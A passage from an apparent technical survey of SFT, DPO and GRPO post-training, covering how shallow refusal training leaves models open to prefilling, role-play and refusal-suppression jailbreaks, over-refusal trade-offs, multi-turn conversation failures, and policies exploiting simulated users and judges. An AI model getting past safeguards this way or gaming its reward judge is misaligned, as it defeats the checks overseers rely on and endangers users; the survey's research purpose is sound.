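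Suppose training raises the chance that a reply to a harmful request opens with a refusal from 10% to 99%. Replies that open helpfully still go on to give harmful content 90% of the time, as they did before training. The share of harmful replies falls from 81% to 0.9%, but an attack that gets past the opening would still succeed 90% of the time.

The training losses probably encourage models to learn refusal mainly in the first few words of a response. The refusals in SFT data tend to begin alike, and a model that has written "I'm sorry, but I can't" is already likely to continue with a refusal. Since the SFT loss comes mostly from tokens to which the model gives low probability, most of the learning falls on the opening. A large change in the probabilities of the first three words can also be enough to lower the DPO loss.

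Several later methods try to extend safety further into the reply. Latif and colleagues mention one that gives the model a special token for retracting what it has begun to write, and another, a version of DPO, that weights the reasoning and the final answer separately. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers written in the character of an honest and considerate person, only a small share of which were refusals. Compared with standard SFT, this generally improved resistance to prefilling attacks, which exploit shallow alignment, and reduced over-refusal.

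### How DPO changes refusals

DPO can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when the preference pairs have little to do with safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave several 1-billion-parameter models the same SFT, which included refusals, and then trained them with DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs that reward general helpfulness. One model, whose pretraining had ended with web text, refused about 90% of harmful requests across three benchmarks after SFT, and DPO lowered that rate by 32 percentage points.

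A second model differed only in its last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which contained harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe replies. After SFT, it refused slightly fewer harmful requests than the first model and had about the same instruction-following and general ability. DPO cut its refusals by only 24 points. Most of this protection disappeared when another 500 million tokens of web text came after the safety text.

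The result was similar when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with GRPO and rewarded correct answers to an arithmetic problem. Both models learned the arithmetic equally well, but refusal fell by 17 points in the first and 6 in the second. Tests at the SFT checkpoint would not have predicted this difference.

However, the safety text did not make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Under DPO, refusal fell 11.3 points less in the second model than in the first on toxic requests, and 13.5 points less on harmless or borderline requests that sound alarming. Some of the refusal that DPO removed was therefore over-refusal, which the safety text also preserved. The protection also depended on the amount of pretraining before the safety text. It was about 9 points after 49 billion tokens but only about 0.5 after 4 trillion, which is closer to the training of a deployed model.

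DPO can also greatly strengthen refusals if its preference pairs favour safe responses, as in the SafeRLHF experiments with Llama 2. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used DPO to train three instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on safety pairs. DPO protected the models against attacks better than three methods that steer a model's internal activity during use. Guan and colleagues did not compare DPO with PPO or with SFT on refusals.

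They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca-Cleaned, a set of ordinary, harmless instructions. The table gives averages over the three models for attacks from two categories, along with the over-refusal rate.

| Model | Role-play attack succeeds | Refusal-suppression attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.1% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| After DPO | 2.7% | 1.7% | 27.7% |
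| After DPO and harmless fine-tuning | 43.6% | 14.9% | 17.5% |
| After harmless fine-tuning only | 73.5% | 39.4% | 16.9% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data undid most of DPO's protection against the role-play attack, but it also made the starting model less safe. After this fine-tuning, the DPO-trained model was still much safer than a model that had received only the harmless fine-tuning, and it refused harmless requests about as often.

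A shop that fine-tunes a safety-trained model on its own refund conversations should repeat its tests of both harmful and harmless requests afterwards, even if none of the new conversations concerns safety. A separate check on the model's outputs can also help. In one test with the 14-billion-parameter model, Guan and colleagues blocked replies when a classifier detected harm from the model's internal activity. This cut the average success rate of attacks after fine-tuning from 50.0% to 4.2% but slightly increased over-refusal.

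The effect of DPO also depends on the model it starts from. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five Arabic-capable models with SFT on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals, then with DPO. Half of the DPO pairs ranked a refusal above a harmful answer, and half ranked a helpful answer above an unnecessary refusal. The test had 10,823 harmless prompts and 1,254 harmful ones. The table covers the four models for which they measured DPO directly. The figure before each slash is the share of harmless prompts refused, and the figure after it is the share of harmful prompts refused.

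| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% |

After DPO, the Llama model refused more harmful and harmless prompts, while the other three models refused fewer of both. Whether either change is an improvement depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage they do. If 100 of every 10,000 messages were harmful, Qwen2.5 7B would refuse about 485 fewer harmless messages and about three fewer harmful ones after DPO. That trade-off might be acceptable for a shop but might not be for a service that handles dangerous material.

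The refusal counts are also imperfect. The automatic judge matched human labels on 88.7% of a sample of 300 replies. Of the 44 replies in that sample that failed to refuse a harmful request effectively, 25 were harmful. The other 19 were confused replies, partial refusals or safe redirections. Training on standard Arabic transferred poorly to Arabic typed in Latin letters. The SFT version of Qwen2.5 3B refused only 34.8% of harmful requests in that form, and 19.6% of harmless ones.

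Results from Zbib and colleagues and from Lu and Guan show that DPO has no consistent effect on safety. The preference pairs determine what DPO rewards, but training on the same pairs can make one model safer and another less safe. Safety pairs can even reduce refusals through likelihood displacement when both replies in a pair are refusals.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning about safety

In *Olmo 3* and *Tulu 3*, safety was at most a side effect of reinforcement learning. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained for it directly in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. Their method, TARS (training adaptive reasoners for safety), uses GRPO to train a model to reason about a request before answering it. They compared TARS with SFT, with DPO plus an SFT term, and with reinforcement learning without written reasoning, using the same prompts and about the same computation. All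 the runs started from a lightly fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

TARS used two rewards. On harmful prompts, a moderation system rewarded safe answers. On harmless prompts, including some that only looked harmful, a general reward model scored how useful the answer was. Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, then measured how well the models resisted four attacks and whether they answered harmless requests that might seem suspicious.

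TARS gave the best trade-off between refusing harmful requests and following harmless ones. Reinforcement learning without reasoning also did better overall than SFT with reasoning, so the written reasoning alone does not explain the gain. Raising the share of harmful prompts made TARS safer but more prone to refuse harmless requests, and had little effect on the safety of the models trained with SFT or DPO.

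TARS's advantage over SFT varied with the attack. In one black-box attack, where the attacker sees only the model's replies, TARS blocked 94% of attempts and SFT blocked 73%. In a white-box attack, which also uses the model's internal workings, the figures were 93% and 83%. These figures count only replies in which the model finished its reasoning properly, which in the white-box attack were 69% of TARS replies and 92% of SFT replies. In some of the remaining TARS replies, the model began to comply and then refused, which a model whose safety depended entirely on its first few words would not do.

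TARS also had the benefit of fresh replies, whereas SFT used fixed answers from DeepSeek-R1. The experiment therefore supports the whole TARS procedure over the alternatives but does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. It used only one small model.

The training data had to include harmless prompts. When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its limit, the replies became much shorter, and the model refused harmless requests as well. SFT can fail in the same way. When Zbib and colleagues trained only on refusals, three of their five models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten steps, and the other two did so within 30.

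In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train models to draft a summary of their answer, check it against safety policies, and then answer or refuse. Training on 80,000 examples improved resistance to attacks and reduced over-refusal, and 500 examples worked about as well. A version trained with GRPO, using separate rewards for safety and for not refusing harmless requests, was even more robust. The training data also included supportive replies to people at risk of self-harm, for whom a flat refusal can be the wrong response.

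A safety reward can rise without making the deployed model safer. Latif and colleagues used GRPO to train VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 800 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They included a system prompt with instructions to refuse harmful requests during training, but removed it for the final test. GRPO produced the highest training reward of the three methods tested, yet the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%, and mathematics accuracy fell from 93.0% to 88.0%. Another method, which used 30 prompts and limited changes to the model's weights, cut the unsafe share to 9.9% and kept mathematics accuracy at 92.5%. The study did not adequately test either method for over-refusal.

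The choice of reward can matter more than the use of reinforcement learning itself. Latif and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. On SORRY-Bench, 39.0% of the pretrained model's answers were unsafe. This fell to 10.3% after training on precise instructions but rose to 55.7% after training on general chat. The audit included no harmless requests, so the model trained on precise instructions may also refuse too many of those.

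### Identical recipes with different weaknesses

Most of these studies tested one or a few pretrained models, so their results may partly reflect chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, then post-trained each resulting model in two separate runs. Pretraining runs on the same dataset differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. Post-training consisted of SFT with safety examples followed by DPO, and its seed changed only the order of the examples.

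Each model answered each of 3,212 adversarial harmful prompts 20 times. Chang and colleagues calculated how closely the failure rates of every pair of models matched from prompt to prompt, after correcting for sampling noise.

| What differed between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of post-training examples | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and dataset | 0.779 |

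Two models with the same data and the same safety training can therefore fail on noticeably different prompts. When the models came from different pretraining seeds, the same one of 91 attack templates worked best on both in only 27% of comparisons. The figure was 67% when only the order of the post-training examples differed. The correlations cover harmful prompts, so they don't show whether over-refusal varies in the same way.

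The pretraining dataset explained 49% of the variance in the overall failure rate, the pretraining run 32% and the order of the post-training examples 19%. Because reordering the examples can change how often a model fails, a small difference between two checkpoints from a single run, such as the 0.4-point rise in Olmo 3 7B Instruct's safety score after DPO, is weak evidence about the effect of the training stage.

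These models are small, and larger ones may vary less. But a company that moves to its supplier's next model should rerun its full set of test attacks and harmless requests, because the new model may resist every attack that worked on the old one but fail against others.

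## Training for conversations of many turns

Most of the tests in the previous section scored one reply to one request. In a conversation, each reply also becomes part of the text the model reads before writing the next one, so a reply can score well on its own and still make the conversation worse.

A reward model trained on single replies can teach an agent to guess when it should ask. Suppose a customer tells a dialogue agent, "I'd like my money back for the bottle." The agent could assume that she paid by card and wants the whole order refunded, then set out the steps, or it could ask for her order number. A labeller who sees only this turn may well prefer the first reply because it looks complete. If the agent's assumptions are right 60% of the time and it recovers from half of its wrong starts, guessing leads to a correct refund in 80% of conversations. If asking first would do so in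 95%, the reward model has favoured the worse reply. A program that checks answers turn by turn has the same fault, because it gives points for correct guesses but none for questions.

### How much models lose

Philippe Laban and colleagues reported an average fall of 39% in performance in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the multi-turn version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, then gives at most one more fact per message. A language model plays the user and selects the next fact.

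Splitting the instructions did little harm in itself. When models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance. They even had extra chances in the multi-turn format, because any correct attempt ended the conversation as a success.

To separate ability from consistency, Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and computed two quantities from the scores S for each instruction:

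aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Going from one message to many lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. In these longer conversations, a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average, so whether a customer got a good answer was largely luck. Removing the randomness in how the model picks words cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 on complete instructions, but in conversation about 30 points remained.

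Splitting an instruction over just two turns caused the problem in the two models tested for this. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

Later models also do worse over several turns. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) revealed the facts in a logical order, which should make the task easier. GPT-5.2 still fell from about 91% to 48.5% over four tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 94.7% to 60.8%. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2027) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on all six of the original tasks. The model did clearly worse over several turns in 977 of 2,989 combinations of model and instruction. The loss varied with the task and the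 model, and strong single-turn performance did not predict a small loss.

### The model's own earlier replies

An early mistake could do lasting damage because the model keeps building on it. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected wrong final answers to problems that the models could usually solve when given in one message. GPT-4o, asked to find the cause, traced roughly 70% to 90% of these failures to earlier replies that were wrong or misleading. The final reply also resembled the one before it about as closely in failed conversations as in successful ones, so the models were not keeping good work and discarding bad.

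GPT-4o's explanations are weak evidence of cause, and Li, Fu and colleagues ran a more direct test. They replayed recorded conversations, keeping the user messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had clearly gone wrong. Most replacements did not change the result, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved it. With about six attempts per conversation, some of these improvements would have come from rerunning the model alone. In a control with Qwen3-14B, replacing replies produced a gain beyond that from rerunning.

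Both sets of results would make sense if a few replies cause most of the harm while others contain useful work. Deleting the history would then be a poor remedy, because it would remove the useful work too. The model would have to avoid producing the harmful replies or learn to abandon them when new facts arrive.

### Which turn deserves the credit

Suppose the refund agent checks the customer's identity correctly in its second turn, misunderstands which card she used in its third, and sends the money to the wrong place in its ninth. The whole conversation scores zero, and the training algorithm has to determine which turns to discourage.

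The simplest method is to give the whole conversation one reward and apply it to every turn. This rewards what the shop cares about, but, as with GRPO, it discourages the identity check along with the mistake when a conversation fails, and it makes each update noisy.

Scoring each turn gives faster feedback, as the tact and progress criteria in *SocialRL* did. But if the judge considers only the current turn, the confident guess again scores highest, so a useful score must include the turn's effect on later turns.

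Preference pairs can also cover whole conversations. A labeller reads two and picks the better one, without having to score either. DPO can learn from these pairs by adding up the log-probability ratios of the agent's turns. The sum excludes the customer's messages because the policy does not write them.

The derivation of DPO is no longer exact, though. With aₘ as the agent's reply in turn m and hₘ as the conversation before it, the best policy π* satisfies

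β Σₘ log [π*(aₘ | hₘ) / π_ref(aₘ | hₘ)] = R − V(h₁) − L

Here R is the conversation's total reward, and V(h₁) is the best expected reward from the opening message, after the KL penalty. L is luck, the total amount by which the customer's responses made the prospects better or worse than expected. If two conversations start with the same message, V(h₁) cancels but L remains. Ordinary DPO leaves out L, so it credits the agent for having an easy customer.

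Shani and colleagues (2024) developed the whole-conversation approach in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. In a simulated lesson between a teacher and a student, their method outperformed RLHF methods that compared single turns. In another setting, where the true rewards were known, it matched reinforcement learning that used those rewards directly.

REFUEL, which Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Regressing the Relative Future*, assigns credit to a single turn. It stops a conversation partway through, has the model write two different replies, and continues each to the end with a simulated user. If the two branches receive rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, training moves the gap between the replies' log-probability ratios towards a fixed multiple of the difference, 0.5. Earlier turns cannot affect the comparison because both branches share them. The conversations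 also come from the current model, so training includes recovering from its own mistakes. In long conversations with a simulated user, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates several continuations of each candidate reply and uses the average quality of the resulting conversations as the reply's reward. Task performance was on average 18.5% higher than for the baselines. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%.

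The gains did not carry over to snowball problems. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested CollabLLM on them, accuracy in conversation fell from 44.3% to 43.3% on mathematics and from 22.3% to 21.4% on code, although the model used 8% to 11% fewer tokens. Their simulated user eventually volunteers every fact, so a model gains little by asking good questions. The test is therefore a poor measure of what CollabLLM teaches, but it does show that a model can become a better collaborator without getting better at combining scattered facts.

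### Learning to wait and to revise

Later methods directly train models not to guess early. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used training conversations in which, one time in ten, the user never supplied some of the necessary facts, and the model earned a point for abstaining. In the rest, it earned a point for a correct final answer. Training started with complete problems and moved on to longer conversations once the success rate was high enough.

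With this method, called RLAAR, Qwen3-8B kept 75.1% of its single-message accuracy in conversation, up from 62.6%, and recognised unanswerable questions 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%. SFT on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro barely improved the share of accuracy kept, to 62.7%, which is unsurprising because Gemini also loses accuracy in conversation.

The proportion of unanswerable conversations in the training data needs care. A 1.7-billion-parameter model kept 64.3% of its accuracy when trained with none and 71.9% when they made up a tenth of the total. When they made up half, it kept only 27.4%, because it had learned to abstain almost every time.

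Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found in *ICPO* that ordinary training on verifiable rewards made models more likely to attempt an answer when a question lacked necessary facts. They call this overconfidence and argue that it makes models more likely to get lost. Yet the same training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in conversation from 35.4% to 47.2%, presumably because the model got better at mathematics.

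ICPO (illocution-calibrated policy optimisation) removes one or two facts from some training problems, then rewards any reply that asks a question, hedges or declines. This raised accuracy to 55.4%. The reported average improvement of 75% is relative to the untrained models. Compared with ordinary training on verifiable rewards, the improvement was 17% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 26% for a smaller one.

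Waiting does not help when the customer states something wrong and corrects it later, since the agent had no reason to hold back. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to revise. They collected conversations in which a model did worse than it would have done with all the facts in one message, and used GRPO on its final reply. The reward was

R = correct + (1/G) × anchor

The first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and G is the number of replies in the group. The anchor is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model assigns to the tokens of the new reply when given all the facts in a single message. A reply scores higher if it resembles what the model would have written without the misleading conversation.

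The table compares this method, RLSTA (reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors), with SFT, DPO and ordinary GRPO. It gives average accuracy over three tests: mathematics and code with facts given gradually, and mathematics with corrections.

| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | GRPO | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.9% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% | 58.1% | 48.9% | 65.9% | 67.6% |
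| Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 69.3% | 66.7% | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8% | 42.1% | 37.5% | 47.3% | 49.8% |

DPO left two of the four models worse than before. Most of the decline was on the test with corrections, where the Llama model's score fell from 58.5% to 36.8%. In each DPO pair, the preferred response was a correct answer to the complete problem, and the rejected response was the model's own failed answer in conversation. These pairs stayed the same throughout training, so the experiment is evidence against DPO on fixed data but did not test iterative DPO.

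Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, closed most of the gap without using preferences or rewards. Their training begins with SFT on conversations in which the assistant holds off answering or asks for a missing fact until it has everything it needs. The assistant then gives a correct answer, which the model itself wrote when given all the facts at once.

In the next stage, the model acts as its own teacher. The original model, with all the facts in one message, writes an answer. The model in training reads the same facts spread over a conversation that includes its own intermediate replies. At each token of the teacher's answer, the two versions predict the next token, with probabilities p and q, and training reduces the difference between them:

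D(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

This avoids the credit problem because every token of the final answer has its own target. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy in conversation rose from 44.7% to 55.6% after SFT and to 71.7% after self-teaching. The original model scored 71.5% when given all the facts in one message. When the intermediate replies came from a fixed collection instead of the model in training, accuracy reached only 60.0%. Most of the second stage's benefit therefore came from training the model on its own conversations.

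Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method reached 92% to 100% of single-message accuracy on mathematics, but it lowered the smallest model's accuracy on complete lists of facts from 60.2% to 52.6%. Copying a stronger model did not work. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama was taught by the 8-billion-parameter version, its score fell from 39.2% to 30.7%.

All four remedies were tried on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with school mathematics problems, which allows a rough comparison of accuracy in conversation.

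| Method | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAAR | 59.8% | Not tested | 79.2% |
| ICPO | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |
| RLSTA | 63.8% | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| *Found in Conversation* | 58.9% | Not tested | 78.7% |

The starting scores differ because the test conditions did, so the final scores cannot be used to rank the methods. The gains are similar, at 19 to 22 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers produced three-quarters of the gain when the training used conversations, and more than half when it used single problems.

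These results only partly support the common view that preference training improves multi-turn performance. Reinforcement learning helps, but so does a form of supervised training, and DPO on fixed pairs can make performance worse.

### Rewriting the request instead of retraining

Liu, Zhu and colleagues think retraining is the wrong remedy. They argue that an early guess is a reasonable attempt to help, and that models fail because they misread what a particular user means. A user who adds a new fact may be rejecting the previous answer, for instance, while the model takes her message as approval. In their formula, the chance of a response R given the conversation C is

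P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

where the sum covers every possible intention I. A more capable model may be better at carrying out an intention, P(R | I), but it cannot recover an intention that the user's words leave open. It falls back on what an average user would want.

Their alternative puts a second model, a mediator, between the user and the assistant to rewrite the conversation as one complete request. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model drew up by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message requests, using five examples per task. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 60.8% to 81.9%. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6% without help, 56.5% with a memory tool that retrieves facts from earlier turns, and 73.9% with the mediator, so forgotten facts were not the main difficulty.

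The mediator clearly works, but the theory behind it fits the test badly. The theory relies on missing information, but the user has supplied every fact by the last message. The simulated users also had no personal habits of expression for the mediator to learn. A simpler explanation is that the assistant gets all the facts together and no longer sees its own bad guesses. Laban and colleagues got part of the same benefit by adding a final message that repeated everything the user had said, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%. The success of *Found in Conversation* also contradicts the claim that training cannot close the gap.

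A mediator may still be the best option for a shop that uses a closed model it cannot retrain. The mediator adds a model call to each turn, and someone would need to check its rewrites. If it turned a vague "fine" into "I agree to a refund to my original card", the agent would receive consent that the customer never gave.

### SFT, DPO and GRPO for a therapy chatbot

Unlike the mathematics problems, most conversations have no single right answer. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), using a scale on which supervisors rate therapists' skills. Qwen3-4B-Instruct played the therapist, another small model played the patient, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each conversation. The reward combined scores for nine skills, such as setting an agenda and asking for feedback, with a penalty for safety failures such as ignoring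 a crisis.

DPO and GRPO training used the same starting model, patient profiles, instructions and reward. Each conversation had ten turns, five from each side. GRPO training generated 17,920 conversations, four for each patient profile drawn, and applied each conversation's score to all the therapist's words. For DPO, the starting model held four conversations with each of about 4,500 patients, and the best and worst of the four became a preference pair if their scores differed enough. The judge therefore scored about 18,000 conversations for each method.

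SFT used different data, training the model to reproduce what human therapists had said in a collection of counselling transcripts. A further comparison used the judge's scores to improve the model's instructions without changing the model itself. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for the nine rewarded skills and for all eleven skills on the scale.

| Therapist | Nine rewarded skills | All eleven skills |
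|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| SFT on human transcripts | 0.147 | 0.140 |
| DPO | 0.342 | 0.308 |
| Better instructions, no training | 0.493 | 0.470 |
| GRPO | 0.593 | 0.611 |

In *TherapyGym*, GRPO gained more than three times as much as DPO on the rewarded skills. On setting an agenda, the starting model scored 0.000, DPO 0.017 and GRPO 0.417. The difference may have come from the training conversations. All of DPO's pairs came from the starting model, so hardly any can have shown a therapist setting an agenda. GRPO kept drawing new conversations as the model changed, so a skill that appeared once could earn a reward and become more common. Lanchantin and colleagues found the same advantage of fresh replies with single answers, but *TherapyGym* did not test DPO with fresh conversations.

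The SFT result is weak evidence about SFT in general. SFT lowered the score for understanding the patient from 0.500 to 0.300 and the score for warmth and professionalism from 0.606 to 0.322. But real therapists were not limited to five short messages or working to this judge's marking scheme. SFT on the best-scoring simulated conversations would have been a fairer comparison.

Better instructions achieved nearly three-quarters of GRPO's gain, which is less surprising given that the original instructions were two sentences long and did not mention an agenda or homework. A team should improve its prompt before trying either kind of preference training, or it may attribute gains to the training that it could have achieved by adding a sentence to the prompt.

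Clinicians confirmed the gain from GRPO. Two CBT practitioners, both co-authors of the paper, rated 20 conversations from the starting model and 20 from the GRPO model without knowing which was which. The average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the average rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20. An outside clinician rated ten conversations from each model and gave average skill scores of 0.189 and 0.689. No clinician rated the SFT or DPO models, so the ranking of those methods comes only from the judge that also supplied the reward. The practitioners found that even after GRPO, the model failed to address a crisis in a fifth of the conversations.

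### Simulated users

REFUEL, *CollabLLM* and *TherapyGym* trained the policy with a simulated user. RLAAR, RLSTA and *Found in Conversation* used something simpler, a script that supplied prepared facts in a fixed order. Both are cheaper than using real people, and practising on real patients would be unethical. But the policy learns whatever works on the simulated user or script, so the quality of the simulation limits what it can learn.

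Researchers check these simulations in several ways, some more informative than others. Laban and colleagues read several hundred conversations and found that the simulated user or the automatic scoring made errors in fewer than 5% of them. The errors put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of the conversations. Huang and colleagues asked a person to match 40 conversations to ten patient profiles, and the person matched all 40 correctly. This shows that the simulated patients stayed in character, though exaggerated versions of the profiles would also pass the test.

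In a harder test, the GRPO therapist talked with two kinds of simulated patient not used in its training. It scored 0.585 and 0.620 over all eleven skills, compared with 0.193 and 0.161 for the starting model. Its improvement therefore carried over to other simulators, although all the patients were still language models.

A policy can exploit a simulated user by relying on patience or goodwill that real people lack. In the tests of scattered facts, the user always supplies the next fact, so the model loses nothing by holding back its answer. Conversations in *Found in Conversation* averaged about five turns. If 5% of real customers gave up each time the agent put off answering, about 19% would leave over four such replies. A model with 78.7% accuracy would then answer only 64% of customers correctly, not far above the 58.9% that the untrained model achieved with a user who never leaves.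 Chen, Wu and Leskovec acknowledge that their simulated user is cooperative. The trained model's accuracy held up in a small test where the user gave false values and corrected them later, but that user was just as patient.

A policy can also exploit the judge. When Huang and colleagues removed the safety penalty from the reward, GRPO still raised the skill score to 0.53, but the rate of safety failures was 0.43, compared with 0.13 when they kept the penalty. A simulated patient is not harmed when the therapist overlooks a crisis, so without an explicit penalty nothing in training discouraged such oversights. Adding CBT jargon to 320 conversations slightly lowered the judge's scores, so that simple trick did not work. But the test used edited text, and a policy that trains against a judge for thousands of conversations can find subtler weaknesses.

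For the refund agent, the shop could simulate customers who leave after too many questions, misremember their order numbers or claim refunds they are not entitled to. It should use one simulator and one judge only for testing. It should also run a small trial with real customers before any wider release, because a DPO model trained on simulated conversations failed with live users, as a later section describes.

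## Results from customer-service systems in live use

A company usually tests a new service agent on live traffic against the system it would replace. The company can use the result to decide whether to switch, but the effect of training is hard to isolate because the two systems may also differ in their model, tools, documents and prompts. Researchers at T-Tech ran a more informative trial, in which an SFT agent and a GRPO agent served real customers at the same time.

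### An SFT agent and a GRPO agent in one trial

T-Tech's agent answers questions about a bank's referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. It can look up records and search company documents but cannot change anything, so it can explain a late bonus but not pay it. Stoianov and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3.6-27B for this job. The SFT agent learned from 8,178 filtered examples generated by GPT-5.5. The GRPO agent started from the same off-the-shelf model and was trained by reinforcement learning on 4,270 past conversations.

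A nine-day trial randomly assigned 19,118 customers to one of five systems: the existing rule-based bot, GPT-5.5, the SFT agent and two GRPO agents with different rewards. The main measure was automation, the share of conversations that closed without a human operator. The rule-based bot reached 63.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 85.2%. The table gives the trained agents' results and their scores on 500 earlier conversations that the rule-based bot had failed to handle. It also includes a fourth agent, trained with SFT and then GRPO, that was not in the trial.

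| Agent | Answers flagged for hallucination, offline | Customer's need addressed, offline | Automation, live | Critical errors, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9.4% | 74.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GRPO, style reward | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% | 2.8% |
| GRPO, final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% | 0.9% |

The final GRPO agent led the SFT agent by only 2.2 points in automation, but its advantage in accuracy was more important. Trained assessors reviewed 800 conversations from each agent without knowing which agent had written the answers. They found critical errors in about 25 of the SFT agent's conversations and 7 of the GRPO agent's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also found claims unsupported by the agent's records in 5.0% of SFT answers and 0.6% of GRPO answers.

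SFT trains the agent to repeat what GPT-5.5 said, whether or not the agent has looked up the evidence. GRPO lowered the reward for unsupported claims in the agent's own answers. In the offline test, 6.0% of SFT answers and 0.8% of GRPO answers contained claims from outside the records. GRPO was less effective against misreadings of records that the agent had found, which fell only from 10.2% to 8.0%. For example, an agent might read that a bonus's status is updated within 96 hours and tell the customer that the money will arrive by then.

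In the offline evaluation, however, SFT scored 8.9 points higher than GRPO on addressing the customer's need. The GRPO agent wrote an answer in 88.9% of the offline cases and the SFT agent in only 60.2%, often because SFT sent the customer back to general routing instead. An agent that answers more often has more chances to give an answer that doesn't address the need. It also closes more conversations, some of which may leave the problem unsolved. The comparison doesn't include how many customers had to come back, so part of GRPO's small lead in automation could come from customers who gave up.

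The live trial compares SFT and GRPO as alternatives, so it does not measure what GRPO adds after SFT, the order most teams use. That combination was tested only offline. Adding GRPO to the SFT agent reduced hallucination by 4.2 points and raised the share of written answers to 77.0%, but lowered the score for addressing the need by 6.2 points. GRPO without SFT gave slightly fewer hallucinations and many more answers than the combination, perhaps because the SFT agent had learned to hand over in the same situations as GPT-5.5.

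### A reward built from checked claims

T-Tech's staff could see records that the support agent could not, so Stoianov and colleagues checked the staff's replies before using them in the reward. A GPT-5.2 agent split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and looked for each one in the sources available to the support agent. It verified 74.8% of the claims. Only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims or questions, and about half of the unverified claims depended on missing or incomplete customer records.

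The checker was set up to report too many gaps rather than too few. In a test on 100 examples, 66% of the gaps it reported were real, and it found 90% of the real ones. At those rates, the true share of unsupported claims in the staff replies would be about 18% rather than the reported 25%.

Editors and developers used the unverified claims to improve the documents and tools. The verified claims became targets in the GRPO reward:

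R = min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2pq) × w_rule × w_traj

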